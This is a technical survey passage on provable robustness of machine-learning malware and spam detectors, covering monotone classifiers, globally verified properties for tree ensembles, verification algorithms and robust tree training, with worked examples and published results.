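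Conversely, every robust detector can be rewritten as a monotone classifier on some set of monotone features. The simplest proof uses the detector's own verdict as the only feature, with 1 for malicious and 0 for benign. Robustness means that the attacker can never change a 1 into a 0, so the feature is monotone, and so is a classifier that just repeats its value. The published proof has a small gap because it uses the score instead of the verdict, and a robust detector's score need not be monotone. For example, if the threshold is 0.5, an attacker may be able to lower the score from 0.9 to 0.8 without changing the verdict.

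The converse shows that every robust detector, however it is designed, is subject to the limits of monotonicity. If an attacker can turn malware into something with the same features as a harmless program, a robust detector that uses those features must flag both the malware and the harmless program, or neither. The converse doesn't provide a way to find useful features, because its construction starts from a detector that is already robust.

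Herzog and colleagues measured how often this happens with Android apps. With a vocabulary of 10,000 features, 32 percent of the malware had a harmless counterpart with all the same features and more. The share fell to 14 percent with 100,000 features and to 3 percent with every feature string. A monotone detector can therefore catch more malware without raising a false alarm when it uses more detailed features.

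### When additions lower a feature

Many common features are not monotone. Suppose 100 of a file's 1,000 bytes have the value FF. A byte histogram records their share as 10 percent. If the attacker appends 1,000 bytes with other values, the share falls to 5 percent, although every original byte is still there. A monotone classifier that treats a high share of FF as suspicious then gives the file a lower score. The EMBER feature set contains several such histograms.

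Gimenez and colleagues compared EMBER with 40 features they chose by hand for an attacker who lacks the malware's source code. These include the number of sections, the number of imported functions and signs of a removed signature. They ran eight attacks on each of 200 malicious files, for up to 60 seconds per attack. The table gives the share of files on which every attack failed.

| Model | EMBER features | 40 hand-picked features |
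|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 82.0% | 100% |
| Monotone network | 71.5% | 100% |
| Ordinary boosted trees | 75.0% | 99.0% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 73.5% | 100% |
| Random forest | 81.0% | 98.5% |

On EMBER features, the monotone network did worse than the ordinary one. This makes sense because lowering a feature can never raise a monotone score, so diluting the histograms can only help the attacker. On the hand-picked features, both networks resisted every attack, but only the monotone one is proven to resist stronger attacks of the same kind.

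Averages have the same problem as histograms. *Mal2GCN* represents a program as a network of functions that call each other, counts certain Windows calls and text strings in each function, and averages the results over all functions. Kargarnovin and colleagues made all the weights non-negative and concluded that injected code cannot lower the score, but this depends on the number of functions staying the same. If two functions have values of 4 and 2, their average is 3, and adding an empty function lowers it to 2. The detector caught all 2,000 altered programs in their test, but these were all variants of one program, and the attack injected code only into existing functions.

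### Learning the features from examples of attacks

ERDALT, the second method of Gimenez and colleagues, tries to build monotone features automatically. Suppose an attacker can replace a call to the Windows function CreateFile with an equivalent call to CreateFileEx. The replacement lowers the CreateFile count by one and raises the CreateFileEx count by one. The CreateFile count is therefore not monotone, but the sum of the two counts is, because the replacement leaves it unchanged. Incer and colleagues did the same by hand when they merged two ways of loading a function.

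ERDALT places a linear layer, which computes weighted sums of the original features, in front of a monotone network. The training data include pairs of programs before and after an attack, and training penalises the layer if the attack lowers any of its outputs. Because the layer is linear, the effects of successive changes add up, so if no single change lowers an output, no sequence of those changes can, whatever its length. The monotone network then keeps the score from falling.

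This proof requires a finite list of possible changes, known during training. If the attacker finds another replacement for CreateFile, such as a direct call to NtCreateFile, the sum of the first two counts falls by one and the guarantee no longer applies. Histograms also violate the assumption, because the effect of an added block depends on the length of the file. Even for known changes, a penalty during training makes a fall in the outputs less likely but doesn't rule it out.

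With 1,033 examples of attacks, ERDALT raised the share of EMBER files that withstood every attack from 71.5 percent for the monotone network to 96 percent. Adding adversarial training raised it to 100 percent. A simpler method, discarding every feature whose value had decreased in any example, also reached 100 percent, even with ordinary, non-monotone trees. These are results against known attacks and not certificates, as Gimenez and colleagues make clear by calling ERDALT "empirically robust".

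### Counting malicious chunks

Chunk voting fails against large insertions because an attacker can add enough benign-looking chunks to outvote the malicious ones. A detector that flags a file when at least k of its chunks look malicious, however many look benign, would not have this weakness. The following argument is an inference from the design of chunk voting, not a published result.

If the detector uses a single base classifier for all chunks and the alignment padding described earlier, inserting content between sections adds new chunks but leaves nearly all the old ones unchanged. The number of chunks classified as malicious can fall only if the attacker changes existing chunks, such as those containing the headers or a partly empty one at the end of a section. If the attacker changes at most t existing chunks, a malicious verdict cannot change as long as at least k + t chunks were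 classified as malicious before the attack.

The size of the insertion does not matter. In the earlier example, the file has 900 malicious chunks and 100 benign ones. Suppose k is 10, and the attacker changes three existing chunks and inserts a million benign ones. At least 897 chunks still look malicious, so counting still flags the file, while a majority vote would call it benign. Counting would also catch malware hidden inside a much larger legitimate program if at least ten chunks look malicious. Like the majority vote, it would not help against bytes inserted inside a section.

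The detector would often flag long harmless programs by mistake. Suppose the base classifier wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless chunks and, for simplicity, that its errors are independent. A harmless program of 200 chunks, about 100 kilobytes at 512 bytes each, gets two false votes on average and reaches the ten needed to flag it less than once in 10,000 cases. A one-megabyte program has about 2,000 chunks and gets 20 false votes on average, so the detector would flag it more than 99 percent of the time. A majority vote would almost never make this mistake, because 20 votes out of 2,000 are far from half.

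Making k grow with the length of the file would solve this problem, but an attacker could then raise the threshold by adding content. A large fixed k would miss small malware, since at k = 10 no file with fewer than ten chunks could be flagged. The remaining option is a more accurate base classifier. To keep the false positive rate at 0.5 percent with k = 10, it would have to wrongly flag no more than about one harmless chunk in 540 for one-megabyte programs, and one in 5,400 for ten-megabyte programs.

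Such accuracy is hard to reach when the training data labels even the icons and library code inside malware as malicious. Herzog and colleagues instead treat detection as multiple-instance learning, in which a collection is malicious if at least one of its parts is. Training on chunks this way would correspond to k = 1, and the base classifier would no longer have to call shared library code malicious. But a single false vote would then flag a harmless program. To keep the false positive rate at 0.5 percent on one-megabyte programs, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one chunk in 400,000.

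## Can robustness be proved for every possible input at once?

The certificates for the PDF networks cover individual test files. They can only be used to estimate robustness on new malware, and the estimate is poor if the new files differ from the test set, as they often do. An attacker can also search for new malware on which the detector is fragile. Trying to certify each file as it arrives would not help much, because the attacker could still send files for which no certificate exists.

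In *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers with global properties, which hold for every possible input. A global proof depends only on the classifier, so new kinds of malware cannot invalidate it, though the classifier may still fail to detect them. If a property protects only inputs that the classifier flags with high confidence, it remains true but protects less when the classifier flags fewer new attacks with that confidence.

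### Why the simplest global property is impossible

The simplest definition of robustness for all inputs would require any two similar inputs to get the same verdict. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) explain in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* why no useful classifier can satisfy it. If you turn a malicious input into a harmless one in tiny steps, the verdict has to change at some step. The inputs just before and after that step are similar but get different verdicts.

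A workable property therefore has to be weaker. It can restrict which way the score moves, limit how far it moves, or exempt inputs classified with low confidence. Chen and colleagues use all three.

### Five properties and the attackers they address

F(x) is the score of input x, and the detector labels x malicious if the score is 0 or above. The function g(F) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ) converts a score into a probability, so a score of 0 means 50 percent and a score of 3.89 means 98 percent. Each property below must hold for all pairs of inputs x and x′.

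Monotonicity in feature j means that

if xⱼ ≤ x′ⱼ and all other features are equal, then F(x) ≤ F(x′).

This property makes additions harmless to a malware detector, and Chen and colleagues also use it to make evasion expensive. They examined 6,125 advertisements for Twitter accounts on an underground forum and found that accounts with more followers cost more. They therefore required the spam score never to rise as the number of followers increases, so that a spammer who wants a lower score from this feature has to pay for followers. Accounts with names of at most four characters cost $1,598 on average, against $298 for longer names, so the score must not fall as the name gets longer.

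Monotonicity is less useful for features that an attacker can set to any value at almost no cost, which Chen and colleagues call low-cost features. For example, one sign of cryptojacking, in which a web page secretly mines cryptocurrency on visitors' computers, is a hash function from a known list. The attacker can rename the function. Spammers can also change how many tweets they post or what share of them contain links. They have much less control over the chain of redirects behind a link, because criminals buy and resell traffic along these chains.

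Stability limits the influence of a single feature:

if x and x′ differ only in feature j, then |F(x) − F(x′)| ≤ c.

Changing k such features moves the score by at most kc. An attacker facing a score well above zero then has to change several features that are easy to change or at least one that is hard to change.

High confidence protects the verdict itself. For a set J of low-cost features and a confidence level δ,

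if x and x′ differ only in J, and g(F(x)) ≥ δ, then F(x′) ≥ 0.

The classifier can still use easily changed features to decide doubtful cases. But once it is, say, 98 percent sure that an input is malicious, an attacker cannot make the verdict benign without changing a feature that is harder to alter.

Redundancy divides the low-cost features into groups J₁, …, J_M:

if x and x′ differ only in these groups, at least one group is unchanged, and g(F(x)) ≥ δ, then F(x′) ≥ 0.

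An attacker limited to cheap changes must therefore change something in every group to evade a confident verdict. For spam accounts, one group describes the user's profile, and the others cover the number of tweets, links in tweets and mentions of other users. Chen and colleagues applied the property to every pair of groups, so changes within a single group are never enough.

The small-neighbourhood property allows every feature to change at once, but only slightly. If σᵢ is the standard deviation of feature i, then

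if |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ εσᵢ for every i, then |F(x) − F(x′)| ≤ cε.

This addresses an attacker who fine-tunes many features, and it forces them to make at least one larger change.

The protection a property gives depends on its constants. For Twitter accounts, Chen and colleagues set the stability constant to 8. Changing a single feature could then lower a score from 3.89 to −4.11, cutting the probability of spam from 98 percent to under 2 percent. Stability alone protects only accounts with scores of at least 8, or more than 99.96 percent confidence. The small-neighbourhood property for spam links is even looser, letting the score move by 15.

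### Checking every pair of inputs

The classifier is a list of rules, which Chen and colleagues call a logic ensemble. Each rule has a value and one or more conditions, such as "fewer than two background threads". If an input meets all the conditions, the rule adds its value to the score. Any collection of decision trees can be written this way, with one rule for each leaf. In a tree, exactly one leaf applies to each input, but in a logic ensemble, several rules or none may apply.

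Rules make the verification problem finite because the score depends only on which conditions are true, even though a feature can take infinitely many values. The verifier therefore gives each condition and each rule a variable that is 0 or 1. It uses two copies of these variables, one for x and one for x′, and adds constraints to keep them consistent. For example, if a page has fewer than two threads, it must also have fewer than five. An integer-programming solver then searches for values that violate the property. Any it finds describe a counterexample, and if it proves that none exist, the property holds for every input.

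Consider an invented cryptojacking detector with two rules:

- Rule A adds −2 if the page uses no hash function from the list.
- Rule B adds 1 if the page runs at least two background threads.

A mining page with four threads and a listed hash function triggers only rule B and scores 1, so the detector flags it. After the attacker renames the function, both rules apply and the score drops to −1, so the detector no longer flags the page.

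Suppose the hash feature must be stable with c = 1. Let a be 1 if rule A applies to x and 0 otherwise, and define a′ the same way for x′. Both pages have the same number of threads, so rule B adds the same amount to each score. The scores differ by 2|a − a′|, and the solver looks for values that make this difference greater than 1. It finds a = 0 and a′ = 1, which correspond to the mining page before and after the renaming.

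The next step turns this counterexample into a constraint on the rules. If R_A and R_B are the values of the two rules, the score is R_B before the renaming and R_A + R_B after it, so stability requires |R_A| ≤ 1. If retraining leaves R_B at 1 and moves R_A to the nearest permitted value, R_A becomes −1. The verifier now searches for values with |a − a′| > 1, but none exist because a and a′ are each 0 or 1. This proves the property for every page, including pages with 10,000 threads.

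The renamed page now scores 0, so the detector flags it. But a harmless video editor that runs in the browser with four threads and no listed hash function also scores 0. Further training might lower R_B to 0.5 to avoid this false alarm. The renamed mining page would then score −0.5 and pass again, even though the hash feature would still be stable. Stability limits how much the score can change, so it protects the verdict only when the original score is high enough.

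### Adding trees and repairing them

Training the full classifier repeats this kind of repair many times:

1. A component called the booster adds one decision tree, chosen for accuracy without regard to the properties.
2. The verifier checks the required properties on the whole classifier.
3. For each property that fails, the verifier returns a counterexample, which becomes a constraint on the values of the rules. Constraints from earlier rounds remain in force.
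4. A component called the fixer retrains the classifier for one pass through the data, subject to all these constraints.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until every property holds. The booster then adds the next tree.

This use of counterexamples comes from program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs from a specification. A constraint rules out all pairs of inputs that trigger the same rules as the pair that led to it.

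Gradient-based training in step 4 needs a score that changes smoothly, but a rule switches on or off abruptly. The fixer therefore replaces each threshold with a steep S-shaped curve during retraining and restores the sharp threshold before the next verification. Retraining can change the thresholds as well as the values, and even reverse an inequality, so the rules may no longer form trees.

The procedure can fail because the accumulated constraints may contradict each other. However, a failure in training cannot produce a false proof if the verifier is correct, because the verifier checks the finished classifier.

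Finding counterexamples takes most of the time, so Chen and colleagues reduced the number of rules that need repair. To train a classifier with the high-confidence property on the Twitter data, they built the first six of its ten trees without any low-cost features. Those six trees satisfy the property automatically, so only the last four can violate it. A classifier with no low-cost features in any of its trees would not need the procedure, but it caught far fewer spam links.

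Beyond the five properties, the method can handle any relation between inputs, as long as the permitted output scores form a convex set. For the high-confidence property, the fixer uses a simpler and stricter requirement, that changes to the low-cost features never lower a score by more than 3.89.

### Which properties the classifiers achieved

Chen and colleagues trained 15 classifiers on three datasets. The first has 4,000 web pages, half of them cryptojacking, with seven features each. The second has 40,000 Twitter accounts with 15 features each, and the third has 422,672 links from tweets with 25 features each. The classifiers started from four trees of depth 4 for the web pages and up to ten trees of depth 5 for the Twitter data, so each has at most 320 rules.

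Every classifier achieved the property it was trained for. The table lists the other properties that the verifier also proved.

| Trained for | Cryptojacking pages | Spam accounts | Spam links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | High confidence | None | None |
| Stability | High confidence, small neighbourhood | None | Small neighbourhood |
| High confidence | None | Stability | Stability |
| Redundancy | Not tested | Stability, high confidence | Not tested |
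| Small neighbourhood | Stability, high confidence | Stability | None |

Another cryptojacking classifier satisfied all four tested properties at once, and a spam-account classifier satisfied all five, with some loss of detection. Chen and colleagues do not report a combined classifier for spam links.

Some of the additional properties hold because the requirements overlap. The fixer already limits any fall in score to 3.89, which is stricter than a stability constant of 8. Redundancy implies high confidence because changing one feature affects only one group.

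The combined cryptojacking classifier satisfies the high-confidence property at 98 percent only because no page can reach that level. All seven of its features are stable with c = 0.1, so changing all of them moves the score by at most 0.7. Since the classifier gives some pages benign scores, below 0, no page can score as high as 0.7, which corresponds to a probability of about 67 percent. Athavale and colleagues warn of the risk of such vacuous guarantees in their work on confidence. Stability protects this classifier's verdicts instead. For instance, a page with a score of 0.3 would stay flagged after arbitrary changes to any three features.

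The guarantee for Twitter has another limit. The high-confidence property covers a change to only one low-cost feature at a time, and the redundancy property extends this to changes within one group of features. Neither property covers a spammer who changes both the number of tweets and the mentions in them, although both changes are cheap.

Earlier methods could enforce monotonicity but not the other four properties. A few of the monotone classifiers happened to have another property, such as one that satisfied high confidence because its trees never used the hash feature. DL2 uses adversarial training to train neural networks to satisfy logical statements. Chen and colleagues trained DL2 networks for each property, attacked them, and found violations in every network for spam links and in most of the others. ART guarantees a property if a particular training loss reaches zero, but the loss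 never reached zero in its published experiments. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (2025) describes newer methods that extend adversarial training to global properties. A network trained this way still needs a separate verifier to prove that it has the property.

### How large a model can be

Verifiers can now handle far larger tree ensembles than in 2021. In *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles*, Varshney, Gupta and colleagues (2026) study whether changing chosen features can turn a confident yes into a confident no. Ruling this out gives a weaker guarantee than the high-confidence property, which also rules out a change to a hesitant no. They prove that the problem is NP-hard even for trees with a single condition each, so no known method is fast in every case. Yet their tool, SViM, solved all 1,290 test problems with two-class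 ensembles within an hour each on one processor core. The earlier method from *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles* (Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) ran out of time on 205 of them.

| Work | Largest model | Change considered |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 10 trees of depth 5, 25 features | Depends on the property |
| Varshney and colleagues | 800 trees of about depth 5, 20 features | Any change to one feature |
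| Athavale and colleagues | Neural network with 500 ReLUs, 561 features | Up to 0.01 in every feature, each scaled from −1 to 1 |

SViM also handled trees of depth 8, but in ensembles of 60. It checks finished classifiers, whereas the training procedure of Chen and colleagues must run its verifier after every repair. Ensembles of 800 trees may therefore still be too large to train this way.

A global property can fail because of inputs that would never occur. Varshney and colleagues therefore direct the search towards counterexamples that resemble real data. This helps find realistic weaknesses, but a proof restricted to familiar data would again exclude unfamiliar malware. Another option is to measure how much of the input space violates the property. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) estimates the number of affected regions within a guaranteed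 margin of error, for ensembles of 10 to 100 trees. A defender could use this count to compare two detectors that both fail the exact property.

Proving robustness for every input is harder for neural networks. TwoSafe, a tool from Athavale and colleagues, improves on a verifier that had handled only 15 ReLUs. It analyses both inputs together and tracks how much their values can differ as they pass through the network, which gives tighter bounds than analysing each input separately. The largest network tested recognises activities such as walking from 561 sensor measurements. TwoSafe proved that changing each measurement by up to 0.01 cannot change any classification made with at least 99 percent confidence.

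A weaker property, which ignores changes that lead to an unsure verdict, held for the same network at confidence levels of 90 percent and above. For malware, it would be useful only if the detector did not automatically accept files with unsure benign verdicts and, for example, sent them to a sandbox.

*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests much larger networks, with up to 9,518 neurons, for global robustness, but for the image networks it covers only pairs of inputs within a small box around a given image. The only network it tests over a wide range of inputs, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, has 305 neurons, and the method solved 109 of 230 problems on it.

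Globally robust neural networks avoid the need to prove that verdicts are stable for every possible input. They use a bound on how quickly their output can change, and certify each new input only if its score is far enough from the decision boundary. They can abstain on the rest. The certifying program also needs checking, because attackers could exploit errors in it. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) shows that earlier implementations had such errors.

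### What programs and PDFs would require

None of the three datasets contains executables or PDFs, and neither do the test problems for the larger tree ensembles and neural networks in the table. As with any certificate on features, a defender would also have to prove that every edit to a file stays within the feature changes that the property covers. For the high-confidence property, the defender would have to prove that every edit changes only the low-cost features J.

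The EMBER features make this difficult. Changing a version number in a program's header also changes the byte histogram, so a property that allows only the version to change does not cover the edit. Adding the histogram to J solves this case, but other edits would require adding more features.

J could soon include almost every feature, since Gimenez and colleagues consider nearly all malware features easy to modify at least partially. If J contained every feature, a single confident malicious verdict would force the classifier to flag every possible file. This can be avoided because many features are easy to change in only one direction. A property could let the attacker set header fields freely but only add imported functions, and leave the remaining features fixed. The training method of Chen and colleagues allows such combinations. The detector would still need enough informative features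 that are hard to change, and every edit in the threat model would have to stay within the chosen limits.

*NNV3* (2026), a tool for verifying neural networks, includes a malware benchmark that translates file edits into feature changes. The edits include appending harmless bytes and modifying sections that contain no code. The benchmark appears to cover changes to given files rather than every possible input, but a proof for every input would need the same translation.

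Hidost's PDF features look more promising because they fall into 42 subtrees. A defender could treat each subtree as a set J and require that no change within one subtree can overturn a confident malicious verdict. This would be a global version of the certificates for individual PDFs. However, if all the evidence against a PDF were under /OpenAction, deleting that subtree would leave the features of a harmless document. A classifier that met the requirement could therefore never flag such a PDF with high confidence, so the requirement would protect only files with suspicious content in at least two subtrees.

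Allowing insertions but not deletions would avoid this problem. The verifier would still have to let all 1,195 features under /Pages change at once, whereas the main experiments with SViM change one feature at a time. The defender would also have to stop an insertion in one subtree from altering features in another.

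## How are decision-tree detectors verified and trained?

A proof that covers every possible input is hard to get, so a defender may instead prove that no bounded change to a given file's features alters its verdict. Much of this work concerns tree ensembles, the usual classifiers for EMBER features. Most are boosted, meaning training adds one tree at a time to correct the errors of the earlier trees, and the detector sums their scores. In a random forest, training builds each tree separately on a random sample of the data, and the detector averages the trees' answers or takes a vote.

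A decision tree's score stays the same until a feature crosses a threshold, then jumps. Its gradient, the rate at which the score changes as each feature changes, is therefore zero almost everywhere and does not show where the next jump is. So the many neural-network attacks that follow the gradient do not work on trees, and neither do neural-network verifiers, which build their bounds from the slopes of the ReLUs.

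Tree-based detectors can still be easy to evade. In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) looked for the smallest change that would fool each of seven models trained to tell handwritten 2s from 6s. The boosted trees and the random forest were about as accurate as the neural network, but they needed the smallest changes under all four measures of size. The comparison slightly favours the neural network, because for that model the researchers had to rely on an attack that may have missed smaller changes.

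### Boxes and compatible leaves

Each internal node of a tree compares one feature with a threshold, and each leaf holds a score. The comparisons on the way to a leaf limit each feature to a range, and together these ranges form a box. Every file whose features lie in the box gets that leaf's score.

A hypothetical detector has two trees and uses two features, the number of sections in a program and the number of libraries it imports. It classifies the program as malicious if the two trees' scores add up to more than zero.

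| Leaf | Sections | Libraries | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 6 or fewer | 7 or fewer | +3 |
| 1B | 6 or fewer | 8 or more | +2 |
| 1C | 7 or more | any number | −1 |
| 2A | 3 or fewer | any number | −1 |
| 2B | 4 or more | 9 or fewer | +2 |
| 2C | 4 or more | 10 or more | −3 |

A malicious program with five sections and six libraries reaches leaves 1A and 2B and scores 5. Suppose the attacker can raise or lower each count by up to two. The program still cannot reach leaf 2C, which requires ten libraries, but it can reach any of the other five leaves.

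The simplest bound takes the worst reachable leaf from each tree. Here those leaves are 1C and 2A, which total −2, so this bound can't certify the program. But no program can reach both leaves, because 1C requires at least seven sections and 2A allows at most three. The lowest total among compatible pairs is 1, from 1B with 2A or 1C with 2B, so the verdict can't change.

A single tree is easy to verify because the verifier only has to check, for each leaf, whether the attacker can move the input into that leaf's box, the range of feature values that leads to it. With many trees, the number of leaf combinations can grow exponentially. If 100 trees have two reachable leaves each, there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰, and the verifier has to show that none of those a single input can produce flips the verdict.

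### Finding the smallest evasion exactly

No known algorithm avoids this explosion in every case. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that deciding whether a tree ensemble gives at least one input a positive score is NP-complete. They show that trees can encode 3-SAT, a standard hard problem. The task in 3-SAT is to find values for variables that satisfy every clause in a list, where a clause might be "A is true, or B is false, or C is true".

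The proof turns each clause into a tree and each variable into a feature. If there are 13 clauses, each tree adds 1 to the score when its clause is satisfied and subtracts 13 when it is not. An input that satisfies all the clauses scores 13. If any clause is unsatisfied, the score is at most 12 − 13 = −1. A fast method for finding inputs with positive scores would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

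Trained detectors may still be easier than the worst case, so the researchers hand the search to a solver for mixed-integer linear programs. These are optimisation problems with linear constraints, in which some variables must be whole numbers. The verifier for global properties used a similar program with two copies of the variables, one for each input. Here the original file is fixed, so one copy is enough. For the example, it has a 0-or-1 variable for each of the four conditions (at most 3 sections, at most 6 sections, at most 7 libraries, at most 9 libraries) and a variable for each leaf. The constraints require the following:

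- A program with at most 3 sections also has at most 6, and one with at most 7 libraries also has at most 9.
- Each tree has exactly one active leaf, and the conditions on the path to that leaf hold.
- The scores of the active leaves add up to a benign verdict.

The first constraint rules out 1C together with 2A. The solver minimises the distance from the original program and finds that adding four libraries is enough, because the program then reaches 1B and 2C and scores −1. This solution is both an attack and a certificate, since it proves that no smaller change works. So no attack on this program succeeds if the attacker can change each count by at most three.

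The program's size grows in proportion to the ensemble's, but the solving time can grow much faster. For one boosted model trained to resist attacks, the solver had not finished after a day on a six-core machine.

### Faster bounds from overlapping boxes

The method in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Hongge Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives up some precision for speed. It relies on the fact that if every two boxes in a collection overlap, then all of them share a common region. This holds because, for any one feature, the range that starts highest overlaps the range that ends lowest, and the values they share lie in all the other ranges too. Discs do not have this property, because three discs can overlap in pairs and leave a gap in the middle.

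A verifier therefore only has to check leaves in pairs. It builds a graph with a point for every reachable leaf and a line between two leaves from different trees if the leaves' boxes overlap. Each possible outcome of an attack is a clique in this graph, a set of points that are all linked to each other, with one point from each tree.

Listing every clique would take too long for hundreds of trees, so the method works in levels:

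1. Divide the trees into small groups, for example pairs.
2. List the compatible combinations of leaves within each group.
3. Replace each combination with a single new leaf, whose box is the overlap and whose score is the sum.
4. Add up the worst score from each group, ignoring conflicts between groups.
5. If the bound is too loose, merge the groups into larger ones and repeat.

In the two-tree example, the bound is −2 when each tree is its own group and 1 after the groups are merged. The verifier can stop at any level and still have a valid bound, which is exact once only one group remains.

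The researchers tested the method on only one security dataset, Webspam, a collection of web pages labelled as spam or legitimate. The table compares the method with the exact solver. The changes are averages over the test examples, on features scaled from 0 to 1, and the attacker can change every feature by the stated amount.

| Model | Smallest evading change | Proven safe change | Time, exact solver | Time, clique method |
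|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webspam, 100 ordinary trees | 0.00076 | 0.0005 | 47 s | 0.4 s |
| Webspam, 100 robustly trained trees | 0.015 | 0.011 | 84 s | 0.3 s |

On Webspam, the clique method proved about two thirds of the true distance for the ordinary trees and nearly three quarters for the robustly trained ones. The speedup was smaller on most of the general benchmarks but far larger on HIGGS, a particle-physics dataset. For 300 ordinary trees on HIGGS, the exact solver needed 68 minutes per example, while the clique method took 1.3 seconds and proved 79 percent of the distance. For 200 robustly trained trees on the ten MNIST digits, the method certified 78 percent of the test images against changes of up to 0.2 per pixel, taking 12.6 seconds per image.

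### Keeping the thresholds apart

Verification is hard because changing one feature can affect many trees at once, sometimes in conflicting ways. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, prevent this by training what they call large-spread ensembles. If the attacker can change a feature by at most k, any two thresholds on that feature in different trees must be more than 2k apart. Changing the feature can then cross thresholds in at most one tree, so an attack on one tree never interferes with an attack on another.

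The example breaks this rule for k = 2, which requires the thresholds in each pair to be more than four apart. Its section thresholds are 3 and 6, and its library thresholds are 7 and 9. If training had moved the 6 to 8 and the 9 to 12, the worst reachable leaves would be 1B, with a score of 2, and 2A, with a score of −1. A program with three sections and eight libraries would reach both, so the simple sum of 1 would be exact. The verifier could then treat each tree separately, in time proportional to the number of nodes.

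The 2023 method builds a voting forest. In the researchers' tests, any two trees in an ordinary forest had thresholds too close together, so the method has to alter trees as well as select them. It adds the trees with the fewest such conflicts one at a time and moves the conflicting thresholds apart by random amounts. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to boosting. It modifies the LightGBM training software so that later trees cannot use thresholds close to those earlier trees have used on the same feature.

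Some attackers have a limited total budget to divide among the features. In a voting forest, each tree the attacker flips counts as one vote, so the verifier adds up the attacks that use the least budget until they flip a majority. In a boosted ensemble, one attack that uses a lot of the budget may lower the score more than several smaller ones. Choosing the best combination within the budget is therefore a knapsack problem, and the 2024 paper proves that verification is again NP-hard. In practice, it is still fast when the budget is a small whole number, such as three features.

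If the attacker can set a feature to any value, no spacing is wide enough. Each feature can then appear in only one tree, which is a severe restriction when a few features are much more informative than the rest.

### Certified accuracy on malware and spam

The 2023 experiments include REWEMA, a malware dataset of 6,271 examples with 630 features. Half of the examples are malicious. The table gives certified accuracy on the REWEMA test set. SILVA, an exact verifier for tree ensembles, checked the ordinary forests.

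| Largest change per feature | Ordinary forest, 25 trees | Large-spread, 25 trees | Ordinary forest, 101 trees | Large-spread, 101 trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 85% | 87% | 88% | 89% |
| 0.010 | 83% | 87% | 86% | 88% |
| 0.015 | 83% | 85% | 78% | 88% |

The large-spread forest with 101 trees has a certified accuracy of 88 percent at the largest change, ten points higher than the ordinary forest, but its clean accuracy is about ten points lower. Calzavara and colleagues found that, on REWEMA, the ordinary forest gave much weight to a few numerical features, while the large-spread forest relied more on categorical or ordinal features.

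This makes the guarantee weaker than the percentages suggest. A change of 0.015 cannot turn a yes-or-no feature from 0 to 1, so the proof covers only cases where all such features stay fixed. If one of them records whether a program imports a certain function, an attacker can switch it on by adding an unused import. The percentages mostly measure robustness to small numerical changes, which the detector largely ignores.

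A bound on the number of changed features is closer to what malware authors can do, since each changed feature can take any value. Calzavara and colleagues report results under this kind of bound for boosted trees on Webspam. Certified accuracy was 91 percent against changes to any one feature, 86 percent against two and 79 percent against three. The 79 percent is not very impressive, because a detector that labelled every page as the more common class would score 70 percent however many features were changed. For ordinary boosted trees, the exact solver exceeded its ten-second limit on more than 90 percent of the pages.

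When the attacker could change every Webspam feature by up to 0.0008, the large-spread trees had a certified accuracy of 96 percent. For ordinary boosted trees, SILVA could only establish that accuracy under attack was between 61 and 97 percent. In a separate timing test on 500 pages, SILVA took 2,142 seconds to verify an ordinary ensemble, while verifying a large-spread ensemble of the same size took four seconds.

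The speed advantage of large-spread ensembles varied in the general benchmarks. On MNIST 2s and 6s, SILVA failed to settle 166 test images for an ordinary random forest within ten minutes each, while the large-spread forest needed 129 seconds for the whole test set of about 4,200 images. But with boosted trees on the same images, SILVA was just as fast in most of the tests that limited the change to each pixel. NP-hard problems can have easy instances, and the researchers had no clear explanation for why these were easy.

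### Choosing splits by their worst case

Large-spread training makes an ensemble easier to verify, and any gain in robustness is a by-product. Robust training instead aims to make evasion harder. Ordinary training builds a tree from the top down, choosing at each node the feature and threshold that best separate malicious from harmless files. Many files may lie so close to the threshold that a small change moves them across it.

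In *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, Hongge Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) instead choose the split that performs best under the worst-case attack. They illustrate this with ten points that have two features. A split on the first feature classifies eight points correctly, but an attacker can move those eight across the split and keep the other two on the wrong side, so none are classified correctly. A split on the second feature classifies only seven correctly, but robust training chooses it because those seven stay correct under every allowed change.

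To find the worst case for a threshold, the training algorithm sets aside the files that lie close enough to cross it. Each could end up on either side, so 30 files allow more than a billion arrangements. The algorithm also has to evaluate many thresholds at every node, so it needs an approximation.

*Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (Yizheng Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses a simple algorithm to approximate the most damage an attacker can do to a split. The algorithm goes through the uncertain files, which the attacker could move to either side of the split, and puts each one on whichever side makes the split worse. On each of four general benchmarks, it found a worse case than the earlier approximation for at least 88 percent of the splits. Training against a worse case prepares the tree for a stronger attacker.

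Hongge Chen and colleagues compared ordinary and robustly trained trees, again with Webspam as the only security dataset. On Webspam, robust training raised the average smallest change needed for evasion about twentyfold, from 0.00076 to 0.015, still well below the 0.05 change the trees were trained to resist. Yizheng Chen and colleagues found that, on the four general benchmarks, evading their boosted trees took changes that were, on average, 2.78 times as large as for ordinary trees and 1.25 times as large as for trees trained with the earlier approximation. For random forests, the ratios were 3.52 and 1.7.

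Only a verifier can establish how robust a finished ensemble is, because robust training relies on an approximation of the worst case at each node. The approximation can miss the true worst case, which makes training too optimistic. It can also be too pessimistic, because it may push a file up at one node and down at another, which no single edit could do.

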